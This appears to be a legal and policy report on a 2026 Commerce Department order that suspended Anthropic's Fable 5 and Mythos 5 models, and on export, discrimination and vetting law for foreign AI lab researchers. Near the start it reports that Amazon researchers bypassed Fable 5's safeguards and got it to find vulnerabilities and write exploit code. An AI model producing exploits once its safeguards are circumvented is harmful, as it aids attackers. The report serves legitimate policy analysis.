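Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and later reported in *Redeploying Fable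 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

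Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a license for something. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere, including inside the United States.

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

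### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the evidence and standards behind the order, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

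On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a license to share Mythos 5 with organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

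The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. So for four days, Anthropic's visa-holding staff could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a license for Fable 5, which was designed for the public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious bypasses.

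### Whether the order covered green-card holders

The order did not cover green-card holders, refugees or asylees. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which Harvard Law Review traces to the definition in section 772.1 of the EAR. That definition excludes lawful permanent residents, and the statute also exempts protected individuals, who include refugees and asylees.

The confusion came from the looser term "foreign national", which Anthropic used in its statement and Lutnick in his second letter. In everyday English, the term includes a Chinese citizen with a green card. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order applied to the company's "non-citizen employees", which would have included green-card holders.

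The distinction made no practical difference to customers, because Anthropic cut off everyone. It would matter a great deal in a longer dispute, because a lab that read such an order as covering all non-citizens would unnecessarily exclude many long-settled researchers and could face a discrimination suit.

### The government's reasons and legal authority

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It did not explain how. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licenses worldwide,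 including for Britain and Brazil.

The letter also relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Using a model probably does not count as an export. When someone sends a prompt to Claude, the model weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer comes back. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

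The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access is closer to giving them the technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, and the EAR still doesn't treat sharing object code with a foreign colleague as a deemed export.

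The legal case is stronger for those of a lab's own engineers who can copy the weights or read the source code used to train a model, because they get the technology itself. An employee who only types prompts is in much the same position as a customer.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who heads BIS, defended the process before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The order had not gone through an interagency review, and he said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He testified that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments.

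Kessler's answer implies that Commerce could impose the license requirement on every foreign person in the world without the approval of the other three departments, even though all four would review an application to let one Indian engineer use Mythos 5. The House members had also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the section on emerging technologies. Kessler described the ordinary practice for is-informed letters, which doesn't settle whether that section required more.

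### A nationality rule without a vetting process

The government had considered restricting foreign staff before the dispute with Anthropic. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced (frontier) models. The idea was left out of the June 2 executive order on AI after companies objected. A presidential memorandum that month, NSPM-11, instead offered labs help vetting their personnel.

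The June 12 order briefly did much of what those officials had proposed, but its stated reasons had little to do with employees. Amazon's report concerned what an outside user could get from Fable 5. There is no public evidence that any Anthropic employee had misused either model or passed it to a foreign government. The order may have restricted access by nationality mainly because Commerce relied on export controls, which gave it power over transfers to foreign persons but no obvious way to take a dangerous product off the market for Americans too.

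A rule based on nationality can take effect within hours, which is useful in an emergency, but only if the company knows which of its users are foreign. Anthropic did not know this, and during the dispute it changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking physical goods.

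Sorting employees is easier, because US employers already have to record whether each new hire is a citizen, a green-card holder or someone else with permission to work. Anthropic would still have had to separate refugees and asylees from visa holders. Once it had a list of foreign persons, it could only keep them off the models and apply for licenses, one person at a time. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

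The port, airport and select agent programs specify which documents workers must submit and how they can challenge a refusal. Anthropic's employees had no comparable process, because the order was addressed to the company. An engineer with a clean record had no way to show that they personally posed little risk.

The second letter was as indiscriminate as the first. It exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees at once, whether they came from Canada or China, and those of every organization in the annex. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but neither he nor Anthropic reported that anyone had checked the employees individually. In effect, the government relied on each organization's judgment of its own staff, much as the Department of Energy does for foreign engineers at nuclear plants. A nuclear operator, however, must first complete an investigation that meets federal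 standards.

The episode cut off access to two models for two and a half weeks, which was too short to show what a lasting restriction would do to a lab's workforce. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China, but the episode is a poor test of that claim.

### What is controlled now

No published and enforced rule currently controls any AI model or its weights as such. The June order was a private letter to one company, and the government has lifted it.

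The regulations still contain an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The definitions published by BIS still referred to 4E091 in August 2026, although some accounts describe the whole rule as rescinded because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The administration has a policy of not enforcing the rule, as Mayer Brown explains and the export-control expert Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk.

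A lab that shares unreleased weights with a visa holder is therefore unlikely to face a penalty under that entry, although the government could start enforcing it again. Other controls still apply to particular information, so if a model gives a foreign employee controlled instructions for making a weapon, the lab may need a license for that answer even though it doesn't need one for the model.

Commerce could also send another letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they release models without following the June executive order, which calls for voluntary government testing. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models it covers. Labs could then apply for licenses before a release, and their foreign staff would have some warning before losing access.

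## What discrimination law lets a lab do on its own

The federal select agent statute requires a university to turn away an Iranian asylee without a green card who wants to work with anthrax bacteria. If an AI lab turned the same person away for not being a citizen, the applicant could sue, because the lab would be acting on its own policy.

### Citizenship-status discrimination

The main restriction on the lab is 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. It bars employers with more than three employees from refusing to hire or firing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals are US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees and many green-card holders. A lab that hires only citizens breaks this rule when it rejects a qualified asylee, even if its motive is security.

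Green-card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. A researcher who got a green card last year is covered, but one who has held a green card for ten years and never applied is not. Erlinda Valencia, the San Francisco screener who put off citizenship to help relatives get visas, would probably have had no claim under this protection against a private employer.

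The section doesn't protect people on H-1B, O-1, L-1 or F-1 visas from citizenship-status discrimination. An AI lab can reject the Indian engineer from the earlier examples because it doesn't want to sponsor a visa. It can also ask about sponsorship in advance, since Justice Department guidance (2019) generally allows employers to ask applicants whether they will need it.

An employer can discriminate by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This exception protects the university that rejects the Iranian asylee. It would also let an AI lab demand citizenship for a job on a Pentagon contract that requires it, but not for the lab's other jobs. Government encouragement isn't enough for the exception to apply. The vetting help offered in NSPM-11 is voluntary, so a lab that accepted it would still need another legal basis for a citizens-only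 policy.

A lab may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen, but only if the two are equally qualified. This preference doesn't justify refusing to consider non-citizens at all.

Section 1324b bans discrimination in hiring, firing and recruitment, but not in promotions or assignments. A lab that hired the asylee and then denied them access to the model weights might not violate it, although the asylee might have a claim under another law.

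### National origin under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin. It protects visa holders as well as citizens. But the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973) that national origin is distinct from citizenship.

Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied for a job as a seamstress in 1969. The company rejected her because it didn't hire non-citizens. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company, holding that national origin means the country where someone was born or their ancestors came from. It reasoned that Congress had long allowed citizenship requirements for federal jobs and could hardly have meant to forbid them in private ones. The company also clearly didn't object to Mexican ancestry, since more than 96 percent of its San Antonio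 employees had it.

Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that only people born abroad are non-citizens, so the policy favored people born in the United States. The majority answered that Congress, not the employer, makes naturalization difficult for people born elsewhere.

The ruling doesn't let employers choose among foreigners by country. The Court said it would be unlawful to hire non-citizens of "Anglo-Saxon background" while refusing those of Mexican ancestry, or to use a citizenship test as a pretext for such discrimination. A lab that hired Canadian visa holders but refused Chinese ones would be at much greater legal risk than the company Espinoza sued. It could argue that it looked only at current passports, but would have a hard time winning if nearly everyone it refused was ethnically Chinese.

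Section 703(g) of Title VII has its own exception for national security. An employer can reject someone who fails a security requirement for the job or the premises, if the requirement is part of a security program under a federal statute or executive order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) repeats the exception in the rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The exception should defeat a claim by an Iranian visa holder whom a university keeps away from anthrax bacteria under such a program. It does not cover a lab that rejects someone because of its own worries about Chinese espionage, however well founded, because those worries are not part of a federal security program.

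### Section 1981 and non-citizens

Section 1981 of title 42, which dates from the years after the Civil War, gives "all persons" in the country the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". This right covers employment contracts and their terms, so the law can apply when a lab keeps an employee off certain work.

*Espinoza* left open whether section 1981 forbids private employers to discriminate against non-citizens, and the appeals courts have disagreed since. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) that the statute doesn't apply to private discrimination against non-citizens, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that it does.

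Most of the leading AI labs are in California, where courts have read section 1981 broadly. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized citizen, sued Meta, alleging that it had passed him over because it preferred H-1B holders, whom it could pay less. A magistrate judge wrote that the law's protection "extends to alien status", according to Courthouse News, but dismissed the case because Rajaram was a citizen. The Ninth Circuit revived the suit in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), holding that section 1981 protects citizens from citizenship discrimination too. This created a split with the Fifth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Must Face US Citizenship Bias Case, Ninth Circuit Says* (2024). A lower-court judge then refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025) reported.

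A California lab could therefore face claims from both directions. Its safest reason for rejecting the Indian engineer is that it doesn't sponsor visas for anyone. Rejecting the spouse of an L-1 manager would be riskier. The spouse can work for any employer without sponsorship, so the lab's only objection would be that the spouse is foreign. California's employment regulations also restrict discrimination based on immigration status.

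### How the Justice Department has enforced the law

In April 2023, the Justice Department published guidance for employers that handle export-controlled technology. Some had been turning people away because they misunderstood export law. The revised version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), confirms that neither the EAR nor ITAR limits hiring. An employer can ask about immigration status to find out whether it needs an export license, but it should ask only people whose jobs involve controlled technology.

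The guidance also tells employers to keep this check separate from Form I-9, which records a new hire's permission to work. Employees can choose which documents to show for the I-9, and many of those documents don't reveal citizenship. So a lab that received another order like the one Anthropic got in June 2026 would take a legal risk if it used its I-9 process to identify foreign persons.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with General Motors alongside the new guidance. GM had combined the two checks and, until at least September 2021, had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. GM didn't need the passport, because export law exempts green-card holders. Someone who had fled the government that issued their passport might also have been unable to renew it. GM paid $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to separate the checks.

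The Justice Department sued SpaceX four months later. It alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged asylees and refugees from applying and refused to consider or hire them. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX had said in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department replied that asylees and refugees can see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens.

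SpaceX denied wrongdoing. General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX* quotes a court filing in which the company said export law imposed "strict limitations on whom it can employ". But its main defense was that administrative law judges inside the Justice Department could not constitutionally hear section 1324b cases. A federal court in Texas agreed that the arrangement was probably unconstitutional. The court's injunction stopped the case for more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025).

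In February 2025, under the Trump administration, the department asked to dismiss its own complaint. The judge dismissed it with prejudice on February 24, so the department can't bring the same claims again. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025) records that a court then dismissed SpaceX's suit as moot. No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law or whether the tribunal was constitutional.

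### Current enforcement policy

The Justice Department now concentrates on employers that favor visa holders over US workers. It relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025, and the first settlement was with Epik Solutions, a California recruiting company that had preferred H-1B holders. The company agreed to pay $71,916, according to the department.

The thirteenth settlement, in August 2026, was with OpenAI. The case concerned green card sponsorship, in which an employer must first advertise the job and look for qualified US workers. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, required paper applications by mail, and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten positions. OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed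 to pay $1.2 million in penalties and set aside $2 million for back pay. In the *Settlement Agreement*, OpenAI denied the Justice Department's findings.

The EEOC has taken a similar position. FBT Gibbons' *A Primer for Employers to Navigating the Trump Administration's H-1B Visa Policies* describes November 2025 materials in which the agency treats a preference for foreign workers, including those on a particular visa, as possible national-origin discrimination.

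An administrative law judge limited this campaign in August 2026 by dismissing a complaint against Boston Consulting Group over a jobs board for H-1B holders. The judge ruled that a discriminatory advertisement isn't a violation by itself. Attorney General Todd Blanche let the decision stand despite a request from 13 House Republicans to review it, according to IANS's *H-1B job ads not inherently discriminatory, US Justice Department upholds ruling* (2026). By the same reasoning, a lab's "US citizens only" advertisement would not be a violation by itself, though its wording could help prove that the lab wrongly rejected an asylee.

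The Justice Department is now less likely to pursue a lab that turns away refugees than one that favors visa holders, but both break the same law. A rejected refugee has 180 days to file a charge, and can take the case to an administrative law judge if the department doesn't. A later administration could also return to the old priorities and pursue past conduct. The SpaceX complaint covered conduct that began almost five years before the department filed it.

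### Background reports in California

A lab can avoid much of this risk by investigating individuals instead of excluding groups, but California regulates those investigations too. When an employer buys a background report from an outside firm, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires the employer to tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report, according to Just Security.

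Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override the law for foreign-influence checks. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), he argued that the law in effect "prevents companies from conducting these assessments" because an employer shouldn't show a counterintelligence report to the person it describes. If the report listed an applicant's suspicious contacts, a real spy could learn which ones investigators had missed.

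Lyons overstates the obstacle ICRAA poses. The law doesn't forbid a lab from asking about foreign employers, foreign money or contacts with foreign governments, and most honest applicants would probably consent to a check for a sensitive job. ICRAA also has an exception for reports an employer orders because it suspects misconduct, but the exception doesn't cover routine screening of new hires.

The case for the law is that these reports can be wrong, and the applicant is often best able to spot the mistake. Many Chinese researchers have names that are spelled the same in English, so an investigator could easily attribute one person's military-funded paper to another. If the lab withdrew its offer without showing the applicant the report, the firm could repeat the error when another lab hired it to vet the same person. Even the government programs that rely on secret evidence tell people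 they have been refused and let them appeal. A private lab doesn't have to offer an appeal, so the copy of the report may be the applicant's only protection.

### Limits on federal rules

Congress could free labs from much of discrimination law by requiring them to exclude certain people. The Constitution would then be the main limit, and it gives the federal government more freedom than the states to treat non-citizens differently from citizens.

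The leading case is *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976). Five Chinese green-card holders in San Francisco sued after federal agencies refused them jobs because they weren't citizens. One of them, Mow Sun Wong, had applied to be a janitor. The Civil Service Commission, which set hiring rules for most federal jobs, argued partly that the ban gave the president a bargaining chip in treaty negotiations and encouraged immigrants to naturalize.

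The Supreme Court struck down the ban 5–4. It accepted that such interests might justify a citizenship rule if Congress or the president had adopted it for those reasons. But the commission's job was to run an efficient civil service, and it had no responsibility for treaties or naturalization. Three months later, President Gerald Ford issued an executive order that again limited these jobs to citizens and nationals. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in the later *Mow Sun Wong* ruling that complicated the airport screeners' case.

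*Hampton* mostly limits who can make the rule. A restriction on AI researchers would be legally safest if Congress enacted it. The Commerce Department could also defend one under its export-control powers, because Congress gave it those powers to protect national security. An agency that only set technical standards would have more trouble defending one.

Courts are also lenient about the content of many federal rules for non-citizens. One example is *Mathews v. Diaz*, the Medicare case that came up in the screeners' suit. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court let the president bar many nationals of listed countries from entering the United States. But neither case involved a private job held by someone already living in the country, and the judge in *Gebin v. Mineta* applied strict scrutiny to the ban on non-citizen screeners. A court might do the same if Congress barred green-card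 holders from AI labs.

This leniency doesn't extend to rules that divide citizens by birthplace. The Supreme Court held in *Schneider v. Rusk* (1964) that naturalized citizens have the same rights as native-born ones, apart from eligibility for the presidency.

### Four hiring decisions

The last column assumes that Congress has passed a vetting statute that requires the lab to refuse the applicant.

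| Lab's decision | Likely result without a vetting statute | Likely result with one |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the Indian engineer because it doesn't sponsor H-1B visas | Lawful | Lawful |
| Hires Canadian visa holders but refuses a Chinese one because of nationality | Unlawful under Title VII | Lawful |
| Refuses an Iranian asylee because it hires only citizens | Unlawful under section 1324b | Lawful if the statute survives a constitutional challenge |
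| Refuses a US citizen because they were born in China | Unlawful under Title VII | The statute would probably be unconstitutional |

The second decision is the least certain. If the job involved technology that a Chinese national, but not a Canadian, needs a license to see, the lab could argue that it was responding to export law and not to ancestry. That argument is weak for most AI research today, because no published and enforced rule controls the models themselves.

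In the fourth case, the citizen might also have a claim under section 1324b. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* says citizenship status includes a person's prior immigration status, so a lab can't treat someone worse for having been a foreign citizen.

The results would also change if the statute, like the nuclear rule, required an investigation instead of a refusal. The lab would have to examine the Chinese visa holder's record, but it couldn't use the statute to justify rejecting them for their nationality. It could reject them for lying about a second job at a Chinese military university, as it can now, provided it asks everyone in the same role about outside employers and would reject an American-born applicant for the same lie.

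## The four rules applied to an AI lab's research staff

Figures on foreign researchers at individual AI labs aren't public, according to Just Security. Politicians and journalists usually quote studies of birthplace or education instead, and these can't show how many people a vetting rule would exclude.

### What the workforce studies measure

The most familiar figure is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. Because the lists overlapped, they contained 217 researchers in total. The center then searched LinkedIn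 profiles, CVs and other public sources for evidence that these researchers were born or educated abroad.

Fifty of the 217 came from China and 14 from India. The study does not report anyone's immigration status. Its definition also covers people who earned any degree abroad, so it could include a US-born citizen with an Oxford doctorate.

These 217 people don't closely resemble an AI lab's staff. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities during those years, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. A lab's new hire may have left graduate school last summer and had far less time to become a citizen than a professor who arrived in the 1980s.

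Another set of figures comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025. It covers authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and assigns each to the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, continued the series in September 2026.

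| NeurIPS year | Authors worldwide with a Chinese first degree | US-based authors with a Chinese first degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | 47% | 38% |
| 2025 | 57% | about 42% |

The 2019 figures are from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the worldwide figure for 2022 is from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The 38 percent figure is from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, which put US-educated researchers at 37 percent. The last figure in the table is an estimate, because Carnegie reported only that the US-based share had risen by four percentage points since 2022.

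The early samples were small, with 675 researchers in 2019. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors through career histories they had posted on OpenReview, the conference's submission site.

The country where someone earned their undergraduate degree is a rough indicator of their origin and a worse one of their citizenship. These figures count a Chinese citizen who went to college at Berkeley as American and a naturalized American who went to Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese. MacroPolo itself blurred the distinction when it described 42 percent of top researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working abroad.

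Sheehan and Zhuang also followed up on the 100 China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who were then working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them at companies. Many have probably been in the country long enough to get a green card or citizenship, but the study didn't record how many had.

Two other figures are best ignored. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 percent of authors at leading conferences in 2024 were educated in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both numbers appear on the website *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, whose connection to the original project is unclear. According to the site, only 11 percent of top China-educated researchers work in China, whereas Carnegie puts the share at 69 percent.

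### What is known about particular labs

When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new "superintelligence" lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. According to a company memo described by Metz and Tan (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*), all 11 were immigrants educated abroad, and seven were born in China. This doesn't show whether any of them needed a visa, since they may have become citizens years ago. These prominent recruits are also a poor sample of Meta's staff, which includes thousands of engineers.

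Broader counts of lab staff vary widely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) mentions a leaked list on which half of the Meta lab's initial staff came from China. It also cites an Economist analysis finding that 15 percent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The GPT-5 figure is far below the share among US-based conference authors, so NeurIPS authorship may be a poor guide to who works at a given lab.

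Visa records come closest to measuring immigration status. The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). That figure covers every kind of job, not just research, and some of those people may have left the company or received green cards. It also omits staff on O-1 and F-1 visas. Metz and Tan report about 6,300 H-1B approvals across all of Meta in 2025.

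Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 securities filing that its positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) says the filing didn't give the number of staff who might be affected.

### The senators' letters

On April 29, 2026, Republican Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks requested some of the missing numbers from nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. The standard letter, reproduced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), contains nine questions, mostly about how the companies guard against Chinese espionage.

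Three of the questions directly concern the workforce. The senators asked how many people in total have "direct or indirect privileged access" to model weights or "weight-adjacent assets". They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of those have such access. They also asked which roles, if any, each company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold.

The letter gave the companies until May 26 to reply, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported the deadline as May 20. None of the nine appears to have published its answers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* includes the letters but no replies.

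Even full answers would be hard to compare. The senators didn't define "weight-adjacent assets", so one company might count everyone who can edit training code while another counts only the engineers who run the servers. A company also may not know how many of its green-card holders are Chinese, since work-eligibility documents don't always show citizenship.

A company that keeps Chinese nationals out of certain jobs could be admitting to national-origin discrimination if it answers the question about closed roles.

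### The four programs side by side

In this table, the designated countries are Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Everyone described as eligible must still pass the program's other checks.

| Program | Green-card holders | Visa holders | Nationals of designated countries | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port card | Eligible | Eligible on most work visas, but not as ordinary F-1 students | No special rule | TSA | To TSA, then a federal court; an administrative law judge hears some cases in between |
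| Airport badge | Eligible, except as screeners | Eligible with lawful status and permission to work, except as screeners | No special rule | TSA and the airport | To TSA, over its findings on lawful status |
| Nuclear plant access | Eligible | Eligible once the operator has validated their status | No special rule | The plant's operator | To the operator's own management |
| Select agents | Eligible | Eligible unless they are nationals of a designated country | Barred without a green card | The Federal Select Agent Program, after an FBI check | In writing to the government, then a federal court |

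For an AI researcher, the last two columns could matter as much as the others. Under the port or select agent model, a government office would make the decision and a court could eventually review it. Under the nuclear model, the lab would make the decision and hear any appeal.

### An invented lab with 1,000 researchers

The following lab is invented, and its numbers are not an estimate of any real company's staff. It employs 1,000 researchers:

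- 400 citizens by birth
- 150 naturalized citizens
- 200 green-card holders, of whom 70 are Chinese citizens
- 250 visa holders, of whom 90 are Chinese, 12 are Iranian and 148 are from other countries

Twenty of the 148 are recent graduates on F-1 visas with permission to work. The other 230 visa holders all have visas that TSA accepts for a port card, and everyone is in the country lawfully. The staff includes no refugees or asylees, and none of the 148 is from Cuba or North Korea.

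The next table shows how many researchers would lose access to the lab's protected work under each rule. It covers the four existing programs and four broader rules that the government could adopt.

| Rule | Researchers excluded | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Airport badge | 0 | No one |
| Nuclear plant access | 0 | No one |
| Select agents | 12 | Iranian visa holders |
| Port card | 20 | F-1 graduates |
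| Bar on Chinese citizens, with a green-card exemption | 90 | Chinese visa holders |
| Bar on all Chinese citizens | 160 | Chinese visa holders and green-card holders |
| Bar on all foreign persons | 250 | All visa holders |
| Citizens only | 450 | All visa holders and green-card holders |

The 20 graduates excluded under the port rule would probably be the easiest to accommodate. They would qualify once they got an H-1B, and until then they could work with an escort, if the lab could find a digital equivalent.

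The select agent rule excludes fewer people, but the people it excludes would probably have to wait longer to qualify. If Congress copied the rule for AI labs and added China to its list of countries, the number excluded would rise from 12 to 102.

The bar on all foreign persons resembles the June 2026 order to Anthropic. It would exclude 250 people, 148 of whom are citizens of neither China nor Iran. A Canadian on a work visa would lose access, while a Chinese citizen with a green card would keep it. The citizens-only rule would have the same effect as Congress's rule for airport screeners. It would exclude almost half of the lab's researchers, including some who might have lived in the United States for 20 years.

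None of the eight rules excludes the 150 naturalized citizens, wherever they were born. If the lab had to answer the senators, it would report 160 Chinese nationals and leave out anyone from China who had become a US citizen.

These are only the automatic exclusions. The select agent program usually refuses one person for every 190 it approves, and at that rate it would turn down about five more of the lab's researchers. The number could be lower, because many refusals are based on criminal convictions, which people with advanced degrees and desk jobs may be less likely to have.

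The prediction of zero for the nuclear rule is the least reliable, because the reviewing official judges each person individually. Two labs with the same staff could apply the rule and get quite different results.

### Three researchers under every rule

A Chinese green-card holder and an Indian H-1B holder work at the lab. An Iranian asylee who doesn't yet have a green card has applied for a job there.

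| Rule | Chinese green-card holder | Iranian asylee | Indian H-1B holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port card | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Airport badge | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Nuclear plant access | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Select agents | Eligible | Barred | Eligible |
| Bar on Chinese citizens, with a green-card exemption | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Bar on all Chinese citizens | Barred | Eligible | Eligible |
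| Bar on all foreign persons | Eligible | Eligible | Barred |
| Citizens only | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The **Chinese green-card holder** would be excluded only by a bar on all Chinese citizens or a citizens-only rule, and could overcome either by becoming a US citizen. If the researcher lost the job, they could stay in the country and work for almost any other employer.

The **Iranian asylee** would be barred under the select agent rule until they got a green card, but not under a bar on foreign persons, because export law exempts asylees. The nuclear rule requires investigators to try to question recent employers, who for a recent asylee may be in Iran. Someone who fled the Iranian government could reasonably fear investigators telling a former boss where they now hope to work. The rule has no exception for applicants whom such contact would endanger.

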